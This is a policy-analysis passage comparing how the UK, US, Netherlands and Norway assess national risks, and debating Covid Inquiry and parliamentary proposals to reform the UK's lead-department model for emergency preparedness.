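An earlier version of the U.S. bill, described in *Senate Report 117-254*, would have had a standing interagency committee assess the risks, report on whether the government's plans to keep functioning were adequate for each one, and write the response strategy. FEMA would then have led a national exercise to test the plan. The final Act gives the assessment to the two officials instead. A committee can be slow, but it would have given someone in each agency a reason to keep working on the subject between reports.

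The duty to assess was still in force in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §822*. The list of officials still included the head of the US Agency for International Development, which the government had shut down as a separate agency in 2025. Henry Willis, who led the 2024 assessment, has continued related research, but that research does not oblige FEMA to finish a plan. RAND's list of his publications, *Henry H. Willis*, includes 2025 studies of infrastructure that the whole world depends on and of what American adults think about six global threats.

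### Whether separate assessors list more

The number of entries is a poor basis for comparing national risk assessments. The British register has 95 entries, the Dutch assessment has more than 60 scenarios and the Norwegian one has 25. Dutch and Norwegian analysts use scenarios to illustrate a type of danger, whereas the British government tries to list each serious emergency. No published study appears to have used a common standard to compare what the four countries list.

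The risks they do list suggest that separate assessors are better at cross-cutting risks. The Norwegian grain scenario and the Dutch work on hybrid threats both describe problems that several ministries would have to share. But Britain, where departments supplied the entries, had also listed volcanic eruptions and solar storms by 2012. A shock and some pressure from MPs had made up for the lack of a separate assessor.

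The evidence that separate assessors include more extreme risks is much weaker. None of the Norwegian scenario titles refers to an asteroid, a global nuclear war or the loss of control over an AI system. The Dutch categories include armed conflict between major powers and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but none is specifically about AI or a worldwide loss of sunlight. Individual scenarios or wild cards may touch on these. Only the American assessment covers most of the extreme risks together, and Congress had told officials to do so.

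The way analysts score risks may be part of the reason. On the Dutch scale, every disaster with more than 10,000 deaths gets the same top mark for deaths. Suppose that, over five years, one disaster has a 1% chance of killing 12,000 people and another has a 0.04% chance of killing 1.2 million. Both get the top mark, and the smaller one is two bands higher for likelihood, so it looks more urgent. But the expected number of deaths is 120 for the smaller disaster and 480 for the larger one. Even an analyst with no ministry's interests to protect would rank them in the wrong order by relying on the bands.

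Analysts at a national body also have a reason to concentrate on their own country. A Dutch government can strengthen its sea defences and will be blamed if they fail, but it can do little to prevent a supervolcano from erupting in Indonesia, even though it could prepare for the effect on food supplies. The Dutch analysts sensibly named a flood from the sea and a new pandemic like Covid-19 as the threats with the greatest impact, and the country had experienced both.

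### Whether listing led to preparation

All these countries have faced one of the listed risks, a severe pandemic, and listing it did not lead to adequate preparation. Dutch and Norwegian assessors had both identified the risk, but neither country's authorities prepared for a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19. Britain, where the department that owned the risk wrote the scenario itself, was not prepared either.

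Covid-19 death rates in 2020 are weak evidence of how well countries had planned, so they don't show which system is best. Norway and New Zealand both had far fewer deaths per head than the UK, though only one of them had a separate assessor. Both have small populations and closed their borders early, and New Zealand is remote. Neither was following a detailed plan for a coronavirus.

A fairer comparison would follow the same risk in several countries after each one listed it, and record when an official was given responsibility for it, a budget and a date for an exercise. Solar storms would be a good choice, since Britain and Norway have both analysed them and the damage does not depend much on how people behave. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so the Dutch pandemic scenario is probably the most informative single case for now. In that case, an outside check on the health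 ministry's answer might have done more good than another scenario.

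## Whether to keep, change or abolish the lead-department model

British critics of the lead-department model have also asked for an outside check on departments, but the most drastic proposal would change who is in charge. In July 2024 Hallett recommended that the UK government abolish the model for whole-system emergencies, such as pandemics and national power cuts. The transport department would still lead on a rail crash, and Defra on an ordinary flood.

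### The case for Cabinet Office leadership

Under the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's published wording, the Cabinet Office would lead preparation for these emergencies across all departments. It would monitor how ready each department was, help departments correct problems, and take unresolved problems to senior officials and ministers.

The main argument against the lead-department model is that one department has little ability to coordinate or direct policy across government. Hallett, the Covid Inquiry's chair, concluded that the model was "fundamentally unsuited" to whole-system emergencies, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, had told the Inquiry that "too much was asked" of the health department early in the pandemic (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil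 emergency planning*). Gove's remark carries some weight because his former department would have had to take on more of the work.

In the case of the unfinished study of school closures, the Cabinet Office would have had a clear duty to notice that the education department was late. It could have lent officials to finish the study or, if that failed, told ministers that the government did not know what closing schools would do.

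The recommendation would not let the Cabinet Office order a department to act, so much would depend on the ministers who heard about the problem. Hallett therefore also asked for a single committee of senior ministers that would meet regularly, chaired by the Prime Minister or their deputy. The government set up such a committee in July 2024 but made the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster its chair. That minister is senior but has less power over a Secretary of State than the Prime Minister does.

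The Cabinet Office's record is the best argument against giving it the lead. In 2019 it moved more than half of its emergency-planning staff to preparations for a no-deal Brexit. If it had been solely responsible for pandemics, it would have had to defend that choice to Parliament, but it might well have made the same choice.

### Why the government refused

In its January 2025 reply to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) agreed to give the Cabinet Office a larger role but kept lead departments for every risk, including catastrophic ones. It mostly gave the familiar reasons of clear accountability and knowledge of the sector. It also noted, correctly, that no single organisation can manage these risks alone, but Hallett had used much the same point to argue against leaving a health department in charge.

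Hallett and the government disagree less than the word "abolish" suggests. For catastrophic risks, the government wanted the Cabinet Office to drive preparation, help departments correct problems and escalate issues to ministers, which is almost what Hallett had asked for. The Cabinet Office was also mapping the main cascading impacts of each catastrophic risk to find gaps and report them upwards. The main difference is that a Cabinet Office minister would answer for a missing plan under Hallett's recommendation, while the lead department's Secretary of State still would under the government's version.

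Even that difference has become less clear. Hargreaves, who still works on resilience in the Cabinet Office, told the National Resilience Committee in July 2026 that the model "worked really well" but had needed adjusting after Covid-19, and that the Cabinet Office now had "co-ownership". Co-ownership weakens the government's argument about accountability. If a blackout plan was poor, the energy secretary could say that the Cabinet Office was supposed to drive the work, while the Cabinet Office could point to the energy department's role as lead. The government could reduce the problem by stating which of them answers for each part of the plan.

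In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), Hallett criticised the January response for "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action" and gave the answer on lead departments as her first example. The government has since published more detail, though it has been clearer about who leads the response to an emergency than about who makes departments prepare for one.

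Both versions also depend on someone recognising that a risk is very large. The government gives the Cabinet Office its larger role when a risk has a catastrophic impact score in the NSRA, and the lead department drafts the scenario behind that score. In 2019 the health department's scenario for a new infectious disease had 200 deaths, which would probably not have qualified. The Cabinet Office would then have taken its larger role for pandemic influenza but left the new disease to the health department. Hallett's version could fail in the same way, because officials would have had little reason to call an outbreak with 200 deaths a whole-system emergency.

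Dame Angela Eagle, who had just become Security Minister, defended the model at the same National Resilience Committee hearing as Hargreaves. She argued that the people who know a sector best should plan for its emergencies, and that a national emergency agency would have to be ready for everything without any of that specialist knowledge. Hargreaves added that people would regard resilience as somebody else's job if the government built a separate system for it.

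Hargreaves has a good point, but people can make the same mistake under the present model. Ed de Minckwitz, the former Cabinet Office chief of staff, told the National Resilience Committee that departments sometimes assume they need not worry about the cascading impacts of a risk that another department owns. He was arguing for keeping the model, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate this criticism.

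### Three former insiders on why lead departments should stay

De Minckwitz, Paddy McGuinness and Baroness Neville-Jones gave evidence together on 9 July 2026, and all three would keep lead departments. Their support is more persuasive because they had worked at the centre of government rather than in a department with its own responsibilities to protect. But Neville-Jones designed the National Security Council and de Minckwitz helped write the 2022 resilience framework, so both were partly judging their own work.

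McGuinness's first argument was that departments hold the statutory powers and oversee the public bodies in their sectors, so the centre has to work through them unless it is given all of those powers. This is a strong argument against replacing departments with a central agency. It is a weaker argument against Hallett's recommendation, because the Cabinet Office could monitor the education department's pandemic plan without taking over the department's power to close schools.

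McGuinness also feared that a country that centralised everything would be able to do only one thing at a time. Prime Ministers usually face several problems at once, and he wanted different departments, industries and regions each to be able to respond. The Cabinet Office's loss of staff to Brexit preparations supports his argument. But spreading the work gives only partial protection, because the health department lost its social care planners to the same preparations.

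McGuinness also did not think a single centre could manage the work that a major war would require from many departments at once. The armed forces help civilian authorities in peacetime, for example by pumping floodwater off the Somerset Levels. In a major war, civilian authorities would have to support the armed forces, as they did in the Second World War, and he thought government found this reversal difficult to understand.

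A war would also make departments compete for the same fuel, lorries and hospital beds, and somebody at the centre would have to decide who got what. McGuinness's example is therefore a better argument for dividing the work among departments than for making one of them responsible for the whole risk.

Neville-Jones, the least enthusiastic of the three, criticised lead departments but told the committee that she had no better alternative, partly because the accountable Secretary of State holds the money. If the Cabinet Office led on pandemics while other ministries kept the money, it would be answerable for work it could not pay for.

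Parliament could vote the Cabinet Office a preparedness budget, and a Cabinet Office minister would then answer for the spending. That would meet Neville-Jones's objection, but Hallett's second recommendation does not include such a budget. Without one, the Cabinet Office would still have to persuade the Treasury and the departments to pay.

De Minckwitz said that the existing model had to be made to work because Britain had neither the money nor the administrative capacity to set up an agency like FEMA in the United States, or to go through another major reorganisation. But he attached conditions: the Cabinet Office should regularly test departments' assumptions and be ready to lead the response to a catastrophe, and other departments should accept responsibility for cascading impacts. Meeting all of these conditions would achieve much of what Hallett wanted while keeping the lead-department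 model in name.

### A chief risk officer or an independent body

In December 2021 the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a government chief risk officer. Peers debated the idea in January 2023, and the opening speaker recalled Hargreaves telling the committee that other governments considered the British risk assessment a gold standard (Parallel Parliament, 2023). That assessment had greatly underestimated the danger of a coronavirus, and supporters of the new office hoped that outsiders would challenge the groupthink behind such mistakes.

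MPs renewed the call for a government chief risk officer in 2022. According to Civil Service World's *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*, they found that nobody in government had the job of forming an overall view of whole-system risks, checking that every department was prepared and pressing those that were not. An officer with that job would cover risks that fall between departments, if they could look beyond the existing list of risks.

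Senior civil servants disliked the idea of a government chief risk officer. Alex Chisholm, then the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, told MPs that the post could blur accountability and encourage permanent secretaries to shift responsibility to someone else. Sir Chris Wormald, then permanent secretary at the health department, also questioned the plan, as Civil Service World's *Perm secs push back at proposals for government chief risk officer* reports. In 2026 Hargreaves made a similar argument about local emergency planning, saying that councils and emergency services would hand their responsibilities to any new local body.

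Their concern is reasonable if the new officer takes over the plans, but much weaker if the officer only checks them. Company directors remain responsible for their company's accounts when outside auditors examine them, and a permanent secretary could likewise remain responsible for a pandemic plan. Chisholm and Wormald also ran departments whose plans the officer would have examined.

The Institute for Government proposed a middle course in a report on managing extreme risks. Departments would still manage risks day to day, and permanent secretaries would become explicitly responsible for contingency planning, but others would oversee and audit them. Civil Service World's *Government needs 'fundamental culture change' to risk management after Covid* describes this as a modified version of the "three lines of defence" that companies use to separate managing a risk from checking it. In evidence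 published by the UK Parliament, a witness proposed a stronger check, in which someone with real authority outside the department would oversee the owner of a risk such as a new pathogen, and independent experts accountable to Parliament would scrutinise both.

In its March 2022 response, the UK Government agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords report. Ten months later, a minister told peers that the government had chosen to strengthen lead departments and set up a ministerial subcommittee rather than create a new body, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023).

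Hallett revived the idea in 2024 by recommending an independent statutory body. It would advise all four UK governments, assess how well the country had prepared for whole-system emergencies, and recommend what capacity the country needed. It would also consult charities and public health directors about protecting vulnerable people. Hallett wanted a temporary version within a year, so that work could start before Parliament passed the law. Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK governments poor pandemic response* describes the independent body as her principal recommendation.

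In January 2025, ministers sidestepped the Covid Inquiry's recommendation to create a statutory body, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. The nearest equivalent in the government's current plans seems to be the panels of outside experts that the Cabinet Office piloted in December 2025. These may do useful work, but the Cabinet Office could quietly stop convening them, whereas ministers would need Parliament's agreement to abolish a statutory body. This matters because the government disbanded the ministerial subcommittee on these risks in 2019, months before the pandemic.

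Hallett also wanted red teams, groups whose job is to attack a plan or its assumptions, with members from outside the civil service. The government's new red team for national capabilities is made up of officials. Officials may know better where the weak points are, but they also have to keep working with the colleagues whose plans they criticise.

Some people who want a new lead body have an interest in the outcome. Alex Woodman, who leads on resilience for the National Fire Chiefs Council, suggested a lead agency for national resilience and proposed the fire and rescue service for the role. Eagle replied that some people in any structure will want more prominence for their own part of it. The fire service would be a natural choice for floods and wildfires, but it would have little to offer on crop failures abroad or the loss of satellites.

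### A Cabinet minister with no other job

In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee recommended a Cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience, with a Chief Resilience Officer at the rank of permanent secretary. It also wanted the Prime Minister to make an annual statement to Parliament on resilience. Its key recommendations did not include abolishing lead departments, so the minister would apparently sit above them rather than replace them.

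According to the consultancy SAMI's summary of its report, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee was not convinced that existing structures could achieve the coordination required. Its chapter on governance also proposed a resilience subcommittee of the National Security Council and a Head of Preparedness in each department. A subcommittee with almost that name already exists, so the proposal would add a chair with time to do the job and a named official in each department to carry out the subcommittee's decisions.

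Responsibility for resilience has been spread across several ministers. In January 2025 the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster chaired the resilience committee. By July 2026 the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister was convening the resilience meetings, while Eagle covered resilience along with terrorism and organised crime. Westminster Brief's *National Resilience* transcribes a Commons debate from June 2026 in which an MP asked whether the British state was structured to deal with the threats it faced, and said they had been interested to see which minister would reply.

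Eagle argued that having a minister responsible only for resilience would be a mistake because risks are increasingly interconnected, and that her other duties helped her see the links between them. That is plausible for a terrorist attack or a cyber attack, but knowledge of organised crime is much less helpful for a pandemic or a volcanic eruption. A minister with several demanding jobs will also tend to spend their time on whichever job has a crisis.

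The witnesses on 9 July disagreed about a dedicated minister. De Minckwitz wanted a named minister with enough time for the work, and a minister in each department who would cover resilience and meet the others twice a year. McGuinness objected that junior ministers cannot get the government to change without senior backing. The committee partly answered this objection by asking for a Cabinet minister. But a Cabinet minister with no large department, and no budget to offer colleagues, could still lose most arguments with the Treasury. Neville-Jones thought the choice of person mattered more than the design, and McGuinness agreed.

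The government had apparently not replied to the committee by early December 2026, which is not unusual so soon after a report. The Cabinet Office published its new expectations for lead departments ten days after the report, but they were not a response to it, because a minister had already promised them in a debate on 10 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### The proposals and the three failures

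The table compares the proposals with the three ways the present arrangement can fail. The judgements are inferences from the duties or powers each proposal would give people.

| Proposal | Risk missing from the list | Scenario too mild | Consequences unplanned for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office leads on whole-system emergencies (Inquiry, 2024) | Helps once officials recognise the risk, since no department has to volunteer | Little direct effect | Strong help: one office must join up the plans |
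| Lead departments stay, with a larger Cabinet Office role (government, 2025) | Little help: the larger role starts from risks in the NSRA | Some help from outside challenge | Some help, mainly for catastrophic risks |
| Several scenarios for each risk (Inquiry, 2024) | No help | Strong help, if the range goes far enough | Some help |
| Independent body created by law (Inquiry, 2024) | Could report the gap but not name an owner | Could challenge the scenario | Could find gaps and recommend remedies |
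| Chief risk officer with an office (Lords, 2021) | Could report the gap and press for an owner | Could challenge the scenario | Could press departments to plan |
| Separate management, oversight and audit (Institute for Government) | Little help: auditors mostly check risks that somebody already manages | Some help | Some help |
| Cabinet minister solely for resilience (Lords, 2026) | Could get an owner named, once told of the gap | Little direct effect | Could press other ministers |

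Most of the proposals would improve planning for listed risks. This is worthwhile because most emergencies come from the list, but it would not help much with unlisted risks.

The UK Government partly disputes that overly mild scenarios are still a problem. In its January 2025 response, it wrote that Cabinet Office guidance already required departments to generate several scenarios when assessing a risk's impact. It defended a single reasonable worst case as the right benchmark for capabilities that are useful in many kinds of emergency, such as emergency transport. A single benchmark works for those capabilities, but it works less well for contact tracing or border quarantine, which planners might never consider if the benchmark scenario did not require them.

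The government also promised to pilot, by 2026, the Royal Academy of Engineering's idea of assessing risks by how prepared the country is for them rather than by how likely they are. This could help with improbable catastrophes that officials have already identified, because a department could no longer lower their ranking just by estimating a very low probability.

### Finding an owner for a risk that has none

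A risk that no department owns will get an owner only if somebody notices it and somebody with enough authority then assigns it to a department. The proposals differ in which of these steps they would make more likely.

In 2023, officials noticed the gap over solar damage to micro-electronics, and auditors later published it. An independent body could have added little except pressure. The energy department and DSIT needed someone to decide between them, which a Cabinet minister for resilience could probably have done in one meeting. By contrast, a minister could assign work on a worldwide food shortfall after a loss of sunlight, but might never hear of the problem because no department has a reason to raise it. An independent body with the right scientists could raise it.

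Both reforms may be needed, because an unclaimed risk gains an owner only if someone in government notices it and ministers then assign it. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30% chance that someone notices the risk and a 30% chance that ministers assign it once they know. The chance that it gains an owner is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. An independent body that raised the chance of noticing to 80% would increase this to 24%, as would a strong minister who raised the chance of assignment to 80%. Both together would increase it to 64%. Either reform alone leaves the other step unlikely, although a determined independent body might also make ministers more willing to act.

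Reports to Parliament could add some pressure on ministers to act. Hallett wanted each government to report to its legislature at least every three years, with an analysis of what it would cost to accept each risk rather than reduce it. Ministers would then have to defend a decision to do nothing. But the reports would cover only risks that the government had identified, so somebody else would still have to find the missing ones.

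The government could also make the Cabinet Office responsible for preparing for any serious risk that has no lead department, just as it takes charge in a live emergency until the Prime Minister confirms one. The Cabinet Office would keep the risk until it found a lead department, and one of its ministers would have to answer questions about it in the meantime. That would give the Cabinet Office a strong reason to find a lead quickly. Hallett's second recommendation would have roughly this effect for whole-system emergencies.

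The rule would also give the Cabinet Office a reason not to recognise new risks, because each one would add to its work. The rule would therefore work best if an independent body could add risks to the list without the Cabinet Office's agreement. Hallett's proposed body could only advise and recommend, so Parliament would have to give it that power.
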